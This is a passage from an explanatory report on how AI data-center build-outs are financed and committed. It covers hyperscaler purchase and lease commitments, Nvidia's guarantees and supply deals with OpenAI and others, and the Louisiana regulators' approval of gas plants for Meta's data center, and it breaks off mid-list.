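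| Alphabet, billions of dollars | June 30, 2026 | September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with more than a year to run | 707.0 | 802.1 |
| Other commitments, mainly open purchase orders | 104.0 | 122.3 |
| All purchase commitments | 811.0 | 924.4 |
| Part of that total due within a year | 200.7 | 213.4 |
| Leases not yet commenced (separate) | 85.2 | 130.5 |

Alphabet's short-term figure is larger than its open orders, so some of it, at least $96.7 billion in June, must come from the long contracts. Even if Alphabet stopped signing contracts now, it would still owe a great deal next year.

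Energy contracts account for a small part of the money committed but have by far the longest terms. In June, Alphabet expected to complete most of its supply agreements and content licenses by 2030, but its energy agreements run for up to 26 years, and the last obligations end in 2054. The energy agreements generally include take-or-pay terms and what Alphabet calls "substantive termination fees".

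A termination fee makes leaving a contract expensive, but it also fixes the price. Suppose Alphabet has a contract with 20 years left that requires at least $50 million a year. Without a way out, it would owe at least $1 billion. If it could end the contract for $200 million, leaving would cost only that much. Alphabet does not disclose the amounts of its fees. The 2054 date is the latest its obligations could end, and some may end much sooner if it chooses to pay.

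Alphabet's commitments grew quickly, though how quickly is hard to measure. Wallstreetcn's *谷歌未来支出承诺飙升至8110亿美元*, citing Bloomberg, reported that they rose by nearly $500 billion in three months, to $811 billion. Comparing the notes gives an even steeper rise, partly because the newer note is fuller. The equivalent note for the end of 2025, *Commitments and Contingencies*, listed only $7.7 billion, all for content licenses, while the bank Morgan Stanley puts Alphabet's purchase commitments for that year at $72.5 billion.

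The September figures raise a similar problem. In June, Alphabet said it did not estimate its obligations under contracts with variable terms beyond the minimum quantity or price. According to Sean, the September note uses the contract maximum where price or volume can change. If so, part of the $95 billion increase in long contracts may come from the different way of counting. The dates also changed, and the supply agreements now run through 2032, with most of the payments expected by 2031.

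### Why the totals don't add up

Several organizations have nevertheless estimated a total. Morgan Stanley found roughly $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at seven companies, the five hyperscalers and the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom. About $1.1 trillion was for leases and $1.7 trillion for purchases, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think*. Such totals give a fair idea of scale, but treating them as debt is misleading in several ways.

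The first is timing. Companies report future rent in the notes as a plain sum of payments over many years, but they discount the lease liabilities on their balance sheets. In the invented lease above, the same promise is $1.5 billion in the note and $1.04 billion on the balance sheet. Adding the future rent in a company's notes to its recorded debt therefore mixes two measures.

The companies also define their totals differently. Alphabet's larger total includes open purchase orders. Amazon leaves out ordinary orders that it can generally cancel, and Meta's $454.5 billion covers only contracts that it cannot cancel. If a contract's terms are variable, Meta and Amazon count the minimum. A contract to buy between $100 million and $300 million of equipment could therefore add $300 million to Alphabet's September note but only $100 million to Amazon's. Microsoft's report for the same quarter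 gives no total for purchases.

Some of the money has little to do with AI. Amazon also leases warehouses, offices, aircraft and vehicles, and Meta's purchases include hardware for Reality Labs, its virtual reality division. Other money is for AI but may appear twice. Meta rents computing from cloud companies, and if one of them is Oracle, for example, the same data center could appear as a purchase commitment at Meta and a lease at Oracle.

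Adding the commitments to forecasts of capital spending, such as TrendForce's $1.5 trillion for 2027, would count some spending twice. When Alphabet pays for servers it ordered in 2026, the payment reduces its purchase commitments and counts as capital spending in the year it is made.

The published totals also leave things out. AI chips typically last four to six years, so hyperscalers have been asking for shorter initial lease terms with options to renew, according to Lichtenberg. Landlords still need some security before they put up a building worth billions, and tenants often provide it through a residual value guarantee. If the tenant leaves and the building's market value is below an agreed threshold, the tenant pays the landlord the difference.

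Under the accounting rules, a company counts the rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Lichtenberg puts at more than 70%. It counts the guarantee only if it will probably leave. A company with a 60% chance of renewing and a 40% chance of leaving therefore records neither liability, even though it will certainly do one or the other.

Meta has leases of this kind that begin in 2029, with an initial commitment of about $12.3 billion. It has also guaranteed the buildings' value up to a combined threshold of $28 billion, so if it left when they were worth $18 billion, it would owe the landlords $10 billion. Meta would be most likely to leave in a slump, when other companies also wanted fewer data centers and the buildings had lost the most value.

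### How much is hard to cancel

Under the terms they disclose, the companies could cancel very little of what they report. Alphabet describes its lease terms as non-cancelable. About 87% of its September purchase total is for contracts with more than a year to run, and in June it called such commitments "fixed or guaranteed". It could probably cancel some of the remaining open orders. Since Meta and Amazon mostly exclude cancelable purchases, it is reasonable to regard at least nine-tenths of the reported commitments at these three companies as hard to cancel. The share is so high partly because the companies leave much of their flexible spending out of the totals they publish.

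If the companies stopped, they might not have to pay the full amount. Axios notes that buyers and sellers could renegotiate. A supplier that wants future business from Alphabet may prefer a delay or a smaller order to a lawsuit. The companies may also be able to sublet space they lease, and they may not have to pay if a landlord or supplier fails to deliver. The commitments also vary widely in length. Almost half of the $159.6 billion that Amazon has agreed to spend on property and equipment is due by the end of 2027, so that obligation will shrink fairly quickly unless Amazon keeps adding to it.

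Some contracts provide for a data center to keep operating if a customer leaves. Meta has promised to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud computing over five years, but the amount falls if the provider sells the capacity to someone else. Alphabet provides backstops, which are promises to cover other companies' payments if they default. In June these came to as much as $51.4 billion, mostly for data centers, with another $24.1 billion under negotiation. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports $98.5 billion for September. If a tenant defaults, Alphabet can take over the lease and use the building itself or rent it out. Crusoe had to find a new customer at Abilene after OpenAI turned down the expansion, whereas with a backstop the replacement is under contract before the tenant defaults.

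### Borrowing against the promises

Many of these data centers, built or planned, depend on money borrowed by someone other than the hyperscaler. A developer shows a lender a 15-year lease signed by, say, Microsoft, and the lender relies on Microsoft's rent to repay the loan. The developer can then build before Microsoft has paid anything or recorded a liability. Suppliers of chips and memory can borrow against purchase contracts in much the same way. A lease that Microsoft could easily cancel would be poor security for a loan, so making the lease hard to cancel helps the developer finance the data center.

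The hyperscalers are also borrowing directly. The Bank of England estimates that their AI-related bond sales will exceed $305 billion in 2026, more than twice the 2025 figure and about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings (Dow Jones, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026).

On November 26, 2026, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank warned that the links among lenders, developers and technology companies were making trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to another. It also reported that AI investment had supported global growth and that the UK financial system had so far been resilient.

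The Bank used "circular" to describe arrangements in which one company may finance a project, supply it and buy its services. A possible example appears in Alphabet's accounts, where the backlog of signed customer contracts includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake. That contract is weaker evidence of outside demand than one with an unconnected customer, though there may be real demand for Crux AI's services.

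The Bank of England estimated the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). This includes debt they have already issued, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities. It is an estimate of what they could have to pay, not a forecast of losses. It also covers a sixth company, SpaceX, according to Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026), so it can't be compared directly with the totals for five.

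### Rich companies with reserved capacity

Defenders of the spending can point out that most of these companies are very rich and that customers have already reserved much of the capacity. Alphabet had $242.5 billion in cash and securities at the end of June 2026, against $98.2 billion of long-term debt, and expected to be able to meet its commitments for the foreseeable future. Customers had signed contracts for $567.7 billion of its services by September, up from about $460 billion in cloud contracts announced in Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) also expected hyperscalers to fund much of the investment from their own cash flow, with about half of the money coming from outside sources, mostly as debt.

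Alphabet seems unlikely to default, but it now spends more cash than its operations bring in. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that its capital spending in the third quarter was 121% of its operating cash flow. It sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock. Its purchase commitments equal more than five years of operating cash flow at the pace of 2026 so far. Some of its wealth also depends on the AI boom. In the June quarter, $99 billion of its $139 billion in pre-tax income came from gains on shares in other companies, mainly unrealized gains on SpaceX and a private company, which a slump could reverse.

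A company's wealth also does more to prevent a default than to preserve a choice about AI's course. A company near failure may escape its leases through bankruptcy, but Alphabet has to pay or negotiate its way out, and it can afford to finish what it has started. This protects lenders and landlords and makes the buildings more likely to go up.

### Oracle's exposure

Oracle is in a much weaker financial position. Reuters reported that at the end of May 2026 its borrowings were about 4.4 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, or 5.7 times including the leases already on its balance sheet. Another $260 billion of leases, nearly seven times the amount already on the balance sheet, was still to come. The rating agency S&P includes these future leases in its forecasts of Oracle's debt, so investors have had warning of them.

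If the $288 billion that Oracle reported for August is spread evenly over 15 to 19 years, the rent will be $15 billion to $19 billion a year. That is about 20% to 25% of Oracle's revenue at its latest quarterly rate, and it excludes chips, electricity and staff. Oracle expects its revenue to grow enough to cover these costs, and its cloud infrastructure revenue more than doubled in a year. *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more* (Stan, 2026) reports that Oracle exceeded its own spending guidance for the fiscal year by $5.7 billion. In the following quarter, its capital spending exceeded its operating cash flow by $5.4 billion, and the gap would have been $16.8 billion without the $11.4 billion that customers had paid in advance.

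Oracle argues that its customers carry much of the cost. In September, Oracle (2026) reported $664 billion of contracted revenue that it had yet to earn, more than twice its future rent. In June, Oracle (2026) said that customers had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of hardware under its large AI contracts, which reduces how much it has to borrow.

The defense is strongest for the chips, which wear out before the rest of a data center. Oracle has warned that its leases may not match its customer contracts in length, renewal terms or price, and that customers may fail to renew or be unable to pay. If a customer with a five-year contract took its own chips away at the end, Oracle would still owe ten years of rent on a building it had leased for 15.

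## Chip orders and the suppliers who finance them

An order for AI chips leads other companies to make commitments that can last much longer than the chips. Without those commitments, chips ought to be the easiest part of the build-out to stop, because companies have to replace them every few years. Nvidia pays other companies to make the chips it designs, and it reserves their output and the necessary memory years ahead. It has also begun to guarantee the leases on some customers' buildings, partly so they have somewhere to put the chips.

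### From a reservation to a factory

One order usually involves at least four companies, and each signs something different.

| Step | What the company signs | How long it lasts | Who loses if demand falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI developer reserves computing | A lease or a cloud contract | 20 years for OpenAI's Ohio lease, five for one of Meta's cloud contracts | The developer, or its landlord or cloud provider if it can't pay |
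| A cloud company orders chips | Purchase orders and supply agreements | Through 2032 at Alphabet | The cloud company |
| A chip designer books memory and factory output | Long-term supply agreements | Several years at Nvidia | The chip designer |
| Manufacturers add capacity | Contracts for buildings and machinery | The plant may run for decades | The manufacturer, once its orders run out |

A company is at risk when its commitments to buy last longer than its customers' commitments to buy from it, as with Oracle's leases.

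Nvidia's own supply commitments rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $95.2 billion three months later, according to Fortune (2026). In its accounts for July 2026, Nvidia put them at $279 billion, up from $119 billion the previous quarter. By November they had reached $390 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). The July total was mainly for memory, under long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달* (정, 2026). Part of the increase reflects higher memory prices, not more chips.

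The products Nvidia sold in the quarter that ended in October cost it about $29 billion to make. At that rate, $390 billion would cover more than three years of production, or about two years at the sales Nvidia forecast in August for its next fiscal year. The commitments look reasonable if sales grow as Nvidia expects, but very heavy if sales level off. Nvidia bases them partly on customers' forecasts, and warns investors that estimates of demand can be inaccurate and that customers may delay purchases because they lack buildings or money.

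Some of these agreements help pay for new manufacturing capacity. In November 2026, Nvidia announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics that support extra production of substrates, the layered boards on which chips sit. Reserving capacity can also keep it from competitors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that Nvidia's buying leaves its rivals without enough capacity at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and elsewhere. If so, Nvidia's purchasing department has some influence over whose chips the world's data centers can use, though no customer or government gave it that authority.

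### What OpenAI signed in 2025

In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts* reported that OpenAI's agreements with Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and CoreWeave covered more than 20 GW of computing capacity. OpenAI estimated that each gigawatt would cost roughly $50 billion, which put the total at about $1 trillion. Its annual revenue was then about $12 billion. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank DA Davidson, said OpenAI was "in no position to make any of these commitments".

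Around half of the 20 GW came from a letter of intent with Nvidia, which was not a commitment. A letter of intent records what two companies hope to agree on, and a term sheet outlines a contract they have yet to write. Neither normally obliges anyone to buy, so the table separates them from the contracts. The sizes are those the companies announced at the time, except for Oracle's dollar figure, which comes from press reports.

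| Supplier | Size | Form in 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10 GW, with up to $100 billion invested in OpenAI | Letter of intent | About 12 GW of "existing and planned" commitments by August 2026 |
| AMD | 6 GW | Agreement that rewards purchases with shares | First gigawatt due in the second half of 2026 |
| Broadcom | 10 GW of chips designed by OpenAI | Term sheet for deployment | First equipment due in the second half of 2026, the last by the end of 2029 |
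| Oracle | 4.5 GW, about $300 billion over roughly five years | Contract | Sites under construction |
| Microsoft | $250 billion of cloud services | Contract | OpenAI also plans to get its computing in Norway from Microsoft |
| Amazon | $38 billion over seven years | Contract | Another 2 GW under contract by April 2026 |

The contracts are firmer than the letter, but OpenAI and its suppliers have not published most of the exit terms. The rows may also overlap, since Oracle could fill its 4.5 GW with Nvidia chips.

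When Nvidia announced the letter, it stated its "intent to invest up to $100 billion" and expected to settle the details within weeks. Zuhair reports in *NVIDIA Says There's No Guarantee OpenAI Will Proceed* that Nvidia later warned the two companies might never reach a final agreement. By August 2026, Nvidia had announced investments totaling nearly $50 billion across all leading AI developers (Gerut 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*), so it cannot have put the full $100 billion into OpenAI. Yet the amount of Nvidia equipment that OpenAI expected to use had increased. As with the expansion at Abilene, the capacity survived in other arrangements after one fell short.

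### How AMD pays its customer in shares

In an unusual deal, AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 10% of AMD's stock at one cent a share. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it buys chips, starting with the first gigawatt and ending at 6 GW. AMD's share price also has to reach a series of targets, the last of them $600.

The warrants work like a discount that AMD's other shareholders pay for. They cover up to 160 million shares, which would be worth $96 billion at $600 each. AMD issues new shares instead of spending cash, which shrinks everyone else's stake. Shareholders may still gain if OpenAI's business makes AMD more valuable, and they seemed to expect that, since the stock rose nearly 24% on the day of the announcement.

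The warrants give OpenAI a reason to buy all 6 GW from AMD, though they don't oblige it to. Suppose OpenAI had bought 4 GW and could get the next two from Nvidia for $5 billion less. If finishing the AMD order would earn it AMD shares worth $20 billion, it would stay with AMD. The shares it would give up are a switching cost that rises with AMD's stock price, so the cost is highest when investors are most optimistic about AI and could almost vanish in a slump.

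### The Ohio guarantee, from $250 billion to $105 billion

According to *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026), Nvidia was considering a guarantee of about $250 billion in July 2026 for the whole campus in Pike County, Ohio, where its customer OpenAI will rent the buildings. It was also considering another $350 billion of financing for chips. Investors disliked the idea. Gerut quotes a fund manager's note that says the yearly price of insuring Nvidia's debt for five years rose from 0.40% to 0.82% of the amount insured.

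On August 14, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had cut the figure to less than $120 billion, and three days later the companies signed a guarantee of $105 billion (Hong, 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*). It covers a first phase of 4.25 GW of IT power, just over half of the 8 GW OpenAI leased. Nvidia has an option to support the other 3.75 GW later. It is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, the developer.

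Most of the reduction came from covering less of the site. If the July figure was for all 8 GW, it came to about $31 billion per gigawatt, and 4.25 GW would have needed $133 billion. The final figure is about $25 billion per gigawatt. So roughly $117 billion of the $145 billion cut reflects the smaller area, and $28 billion reflects narrower terms. If Nvidia took up its option at the same rate, the total would return to almost $200 billion. OpenAI's lease still covers the whole campus. The change dealt with investors' objection to Nvidia's risk without making the project smaller.

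According to *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026), Nvidia has to pay only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must first try to rent the site to someone else at the same price and, if that fails, to sell it. Nvidia then covers any remaining shortfall from a guaranteed minimum value, as Meta has promised to do for some of its landlords. OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

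Dina describes this as a guarantee of the buildings' value, not of OpenAI's rent. Nvidia's own account, *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, makes the distinction less clear, because it mentions "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as a commitment on the value of the site. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* explains that the minimum value includes data center, power and transmission costs. Nvidia is therefore supporting electricity infrastructure too.

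Nvidia's guarantee takes effect for each of the nine data centers in the first phase only once that center is ready, which Nvidia expects to happen between 2028 and 2030. If OpenAI pulled out now, Nvidia would probably owe nothing under the guarantee, and SB Energy and its lenders would bear the loss on whatever they had built. Nvidia's exposure then shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent, and the guarantee can end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. As of October 25, Nvidia had made no payments under any of its guarantees, which together could reach $118 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

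### Why a supplier lends its credit

Nvidia argues that AI developers are growing faster than their credit. A company like OpenAI may have plenty of customers and still lack the long financial record that a bank wants before it lends against a 20-year lease. Nvidia knows the market for computing better than most banks do, and could probably find another tenant more easily. Its chips also run many kinds of software for many kinds of customer, so Nvidia expects that another company could use the Ohio site if OpenAI didn't need it.

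Nvidia uses a different arrangement for smaller cloud companies. It sells them chips and promises to rent some of the computing back, typically for six years. If the cloud company finds a customer who will pay more, it can sell them the capacity instead, and Nvidia's obligation falls. These promises came to $36 billion in July 2026, according to Nvidia. Banks are more willing to lend to the cloud companies because Nvidia has committed to pay for a minimum share of the capacity. In return, Nvidia takes part of the rental income above that minimum. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and now also its interim chief executive, told investors that "we get paid twice", once for the hardware and again from the rent.

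Critics call such deals circular financing, but Nvidia denies it, saying that OpenAI will pay the lease. That is a fair answer as long as OpenAI has the money, but the guarantee is there in case it doesn't. Danni Hewson, an analyst at the investment platform AJ Bell, was less worried. She said in Rooprai and Bautzer's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* that some circularity was always likely with so few large companies in the field, and that the test is whether the investments earn decent returns.

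More seriously, Nvidia could lose money in several ways at once. In August, Kress expected AI developers to provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year. If one of the largest ran out of money, Nvidia would lose sales. Nvidia also held $99 billion of equity investments in July, and its shares in AI companies would probably fall in value. Customers already owed it $63 billion, according to Tunguz (2026), and might be slow to pay. Its average wait for payment had risen from 45 days to 60. Nvidia would still have to take the memory it had ordered. If other developers were also in trouble, SB Energy would struggle to find a new tenant, and the Ohio guarantee would then cost Nvidia the most.

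Nvidia can absorb large losses. It earned $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended in October, so the full $105 billion is less than two quarters' profit at that rate. Profits would be lower in a slump, but a default by OpenAI alone would be unlikely to bankrupt Nvidia. Its support also gives it a strong interest in keeping construction going. With $390 billion of parts on the way, it needs customers who have space, power and credit, and it may find it cheaper to help a weak customer than to look for other buyers.

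In August, Nvidia also joined six financial institutions in a plan to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. A small regulatory decision made this easier. The Dodd-Frank Act generally requires firms that package loans into securities to keep some of the risk, but Hong reports that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission concluded in July that the rule did not apply to certain data center debt. Their interpretation may affect how many data centers the country builds, though they had no mandate to consider that question.

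### How long a processor stays useful

The best reason to think all this is reversible is that the chips don't last. They are usually estimated to last four to six years, so every chip installed in 2026 will need replacing by about 2032, and somebody has to decide to pay for that. In Ohio, Nvidia expects to earn $150 billion to $200 billion from each generation of chips in the first phase alone. If OpenAI replaced them every five years, the site would need four sets during the lease, costing $600 billion to $800 billion, but the lease alone doesn't commit OpenAI to buying the last three.

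Customers stop buying an old chip design quite soon, but those who already own the chips keep running them, so how long a chip lasts depends on whether you measure sales or use. Nvidia's Hopper design brought in only about $2 billion of the company's $57 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2025, its thirteenth on sale, according to VectorShift. Nvidia said on its earnings call for that quarter that Hopper chips, and even those of the Ampere generation introduced in 2020, were fully in use.

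Full use after five years supports the longer estimates of useful life, but computing was scarce at the time, and customers will rent even old chips in a shortage. The figure also doesn't show what the old chips earned. If a newer chip does the same work with much less electricity, an old one can be busy and still be worth little. Futurum's *NVIDIA's Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI's Ohio Data Center* adds that the chips lose value on a schedule that only Nvidia controls, because it decides when to release better ones. This makes the chips awkward security for a loan.

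Even with short-lived chips, a halt to orders would take effect slowly. Suppose chips last exactly five years and the world has doubled its purchases every year, from 1 million to 2, 4, 8 and 16 million. It now has 31 million chips in use, more than half of them bought in the past year. If everyone stopped buying, 30 million would still be running after one year, 24 million after three, 16 million after four and none after five. Anyone who wanted to cut computing by more than about a tenth within two years would have to switch off working chips.

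### What remains when the chips are gone

Lenders can finance land, building shells and grid connections over 30 years, according to Futurum. These outlast the first chips, and replacing the chips will then be cheaper than starting again elsewhere. Nvidia presents this to investors as an advantage, since a site it has secured once can take several generations of its chips.

The saving can be estimated from Nvidia's figures. It puts total spending at $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, and its expected revenue in Ohio works out to about $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. At the midpoints, chips and related equipment are about three-quarters of the cost, so a company that already has a site saves at most about a quarter when it installs the next generation. That will persuade some undecided companies to continue, but if demand for AI had collapsed, few would spend $41 billion on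 chips to avoid wasting a $14 billion building. A tenant that couldn't get out of its lease might refill the building in less favorable conditions, if the new chips earned enough to cover their own cost and some of the rent.

Factories are easier to put to other uses. Phones and ordinary computers need memory too, and Peddie notes in *Nvidia financial results for Q2'26–FY'27* that high memory prices were holding back demand for personal computers. If AI companies cut their orders, memory makers could probably sell some of the freed capacity to phone and computer makers at lower prices. They would lose money, but their plants would not commit anyone to AI.

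SB Energy expects to build about 9.2 GW of gas-fired generation in Ohio, and power plants on that scale are harder to redirect. The lease also requires the first 4.25 GW to use Nvidia's chips for 20 years, with limited exceptions, regardless of how long the equipment lasts. OpenAI can decide in 2033 whether to buy another set of chips, but it may not be free to install a competitor's there, even if they are better by then.

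## Louisiana: three gas plants for one data center, then seven more

A Louisiana utility needs permission from the Louisiana Public Service Commission, a body of five elected officials, before it can build a gas plant and charge its customers for it. In August 2025 the commission approved three gas plants for a data center that Meta is building in Richland Parish, in the poor northeast of the state. The utility, Entergy Louisiana, has since asked for seven more, and the commission is due to vote on those on December 16, 2026, without having voted on all ten together.

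| Date | What the commissioners had to decide | What they did not decide |
|---|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Whether to certify three gas plants (2,262 MW) and a power line | Meta's contract with Entergy, or how large the campus should become |
| December 17, 2025 | Whether to waive competitive bidding for plants that serve large new customers | Any particular plant, or how many such customers the state should take on |
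| April 2026 | Whether seven more plants (5,200 MW) could go ahead without a judge's recommendation | Whether to build them |
| August 12, 2026 | Whether to allow subpoenas for Meta's figures on jobs and power demand | Whether to build them |
| December 16, 2026 (scheduled) | Whether to certify the seven plants | Whether to have approved the first three |

### The question in August 2025

Entergy filed its first application on October 30, 2024, before the public knew who the customer was. It wanted to build three gas plants of 754 MW each for $3.2 billion, S&P Global (2024) reported. Floodlight's *Huge gas plant eyed to power mystery $5B Louisiana data center* put the data center's cost at $5 billion. Five weeks after the filing, Meta confirmed that the data center was its own and would cost $10 billion, according to Power Magazine's *Entergy Louisiana Eyes 2.2 GW of New Gas-Fired Generation*.

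The commission's staff and outside parties sent Entergy more than 1,400 requests for information, and a judge held a three-day hearing in July 2025. The judge was supposed to make a recommendation, and the commissioners expected to vote in October. But Entergy had reached a settlement with the staff, Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable energy association, and it asked for a vote in August instead. *Entergy Louisiana gains regulatory approval for massive Meta power project* (Muller, 2025) reports that the commissioners agreed to vote without waiting for the judge. Larry Hand, an Entergy vice president, told them the company would have asked them to approve the settlement whatever the judge recommended.

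Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) directly presented the commissioners with the "important policy question" of whether to "certify the necessary resources to facilitate service to an economically transformative customer". They heard hours of public comment, much of it hostile, and approved the settlement four to one.

Foster Campbell's vote is some of the best evidence that officials decided parts of the build-out openly. Campbell, who represents the area, said he was for the project "1,000%" because 21% of the people in one nearby parish had moved away in ten years. Supporters expected up to 500 permanent jobs.

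The commissioners did not approve the contract that sets what Meta pays and for how long, and the settlement states this explicitly. Much of the contract is confidential. Entergy can change it without asking the commission first, but must report any important change within 30 days. The commission kept the power to review how Entergy manages the contract and to make shareholders pay Entergy's imprudent costs. Logan Burke, director of the consumer group Alliance for Affordable Energy, told Muller that the commission had not historically forced Entergy to absorb such losses.

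The settlement also treated gas and solar power differently. It certified the three gas plants by name, while no solar project had approval yet. It allowed Entergy to look for 1,500 MW of solar to match Meta's use, and Entergy promised its "commercially reasonable best efforts" to bring the first 500 MW to the commission within six months.

### Who looked at the full campus?

The possibility of a much larger campus was public before the vote. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had talked about 5 GW, and Bloomberg's *Entergy to Build Three Gas Plants for Meta's Biggest Data Center* gave the same figure for the site at full capacity. According to the session transcript (Louisiana Public Service Commission, 2025), Commissioner Davante Lewis asked Hand how Entergy was planning for the range between 2.2 GW and 5 GW. Hand answered that Entergy was planning for Meta's peak demand of 2.2 GW.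 He didn't mention any study of what 5 GW would require, and the settlement covered only the plants for 2.2 GW.

Entergy had good reason not to build for 5 GW, because Meta had signed up for less and a utility that builds ahead of its contracts may end up with plants nobody needs. But the commission could have asked for a rough estimate of the plants, power lines and cost of the full campus without approving any of it. Lewis had asked for what Etzioni would call the wide-angle picture, but got the close-up from Hand.

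Lewis cast the only vote against the settlement. He had supported the data center before, but after hearing the testimony he told reporters that "there's a lot of things I just can't verify at the moment". He objected that "a third party's corporate goals led to the basis of this deal" (S&P Global, *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center*, 2025). According to Tomich's *Louisiana bets big on Meta, approving major gas power expansion* (2025), Lewis thought the settlement did too little to protect other customers from the financial risk.

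Some of the state's largest industrial companies agreed with him about the risk. The Louisiana Energy Users Group, whose members include Dow and ExxonMobil, estimated that the data center would raise Entergy's electricity needs in Louisiana by about 30%. It called the cost and risk to existing customers unprecedented.

### Fifteen years of payments, thirty years of plant

Meta's contract lasts 15 years, about half the life of a gas plant. Under straight-line depreciation, a utility spreads a plant's cost evenly over its life, so $3.2 billion over 30 years comes to about $107 million a year. When the contract ends, half the cost, $1.6 billion, is still unpaid.

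Customers also pay the utility a return on the part of the cost that hasn't been paid off. If the return is 7% a year (an invented figure), the plants cost customers about $4.2 billion in the first 15 years and $2.5 billion in the next 15, before fuel and upkeep. If Meta pays everything for the first 15 years and then leaves, it will have paid about 63% of the total rather than half, but other customers will owe $2.5 billion rather than $1.6 billion.

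The timing may widen the gap. Hand told the commissioners that the contract would end in 2041, but Entergy expects to open two of the plants in late 2028 and the third by the end of 2029, so they would have run for only 11 to 13 years when the contract ends. If the three cost about the same and Entergy starts depreciating each one when it opens, roughly $1.9 billion will still be unpaid. The settlement does let Entergy hold back some of Meta's payments and use them to lower rates later. If that reserve runs out, Entergy can ask the commission for permission to recover the shortfall.

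Other customers have more protection during the 15 years. The commission's consultants said that Meta's minimum bill covers "100% of the cost of these three new generators", and Meta owes that minimum even if it uses little power. Its parent company, Meta Platforms, guarantees the payments. The guarantee is probably strong, although by September 2026 Meta had also promised $355.7 billion in rent on buildings that weren't ready.

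The consultants' "100%" seems to mean the full cost in each year of the contract rather than the full cost of the plants, because Hand described the plants as "half paid for" when the contract ends. Lane Sisung, one of the consultants, acknowledged that customers might have to pay the remaining costs if Meta then abandoned the site, but he called this "a possibility" and not "a likelihood".

If Meta leaves before the 15 years are up, it owes a termination fee. S&P Global reported that the fee doesn't cover the full cost of the project because Entergy and the commission's staff couldn't get Meta to agree to that. Entergy would have to ask the commission how to use the fee, and would have to try to get the most value from the spare plants. Other customers also bear some costs from the start. The Center Square reported that Meta would pay $1.2 billion for substations and transmission upgrades,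 but ratepayers were responsible for at least $470 million for a new 60-mile line.

### Entergy's answer: an aging fleet

Hand doubted that Meta would invest more than $10 billion and walk away after 15 years. If it did, he said, Louisiana would have "a gift paid for by Meta". Louisiana shares an electricity region with Arkansas, Mississippi and part of Texas. By 2041, according to Hand, about 10,000 MW of the region's steam plants will be more than 55 years old, and about 17,000 MW of its newer gas plants will be 30 to 40 years old. Many of these plants will need replacing. He expected the deal to change an average customer's monthly bill by about a dollar, up or down.

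This is a strong answer to the claim that customers would lose the whole $1.6 billion. The stranded cost is the unpaid balance minus what the plants are still worth. If customers needed the plants in 2041 and would otherwise have paid $1.2 billion for equally good ones, the stranded cost would be $400 million. If they would otherwise have paid $2 billion, there would be no stranded cost and they would save $400 million. Before the Meta deal, Entergy's plans already assumed that it would open four new gas plants between 2041 and 2044, so it did not invent the need to justify the deal.

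But Hand's answer also means that Louisiana chose in 2025 what would replace some of its power plants in 2041. This is path dependence, because by then a new solar farm or nuclear plant would have to compete with gas plants that were already built and needed only fuel and upkeep.

The answer also gets weaker as Meta's campus grows. Three plants might fit well into the gap that Entergy expected in the 2040s. Entergy had planned four plants for that period, two of them of a simpler type. If the other two were each the size of the plants in Richland Parish, Meta's ten plants, with a capacity of about 7.5 GW, would far exceed them. Other utilities in the region might buy the extra power, but Entergy would need to find these buyers.

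### An exception becomes a rule

Louisiana normally requires a utility to seek competing bids before it builds its own power plant. Entergy got an exemption for the first three plants "based upon the specific facts and circumstances presented in this case". Hand said that formal bidding would have taken another year and that Meta needed the power sooner. Entergy argued that it had tested prices in other ways. It had used the results of a tender for turbines in Texas, which attracted three bidders, and contractors' bids for the third Louisiana plant were slightly higher than the prices it had negotiated for the first two.

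Four months later, the commission made the exemption available to every project of the same kind. The Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Minutes from December 17, 2025 Open Session* (2025) contain the full text of the measure, known as the Lightning directive. It waives the bidding rules if a utility can show that:

- it has a signed contract of at least 15 years with a new or expanding customer who wants power within five years;
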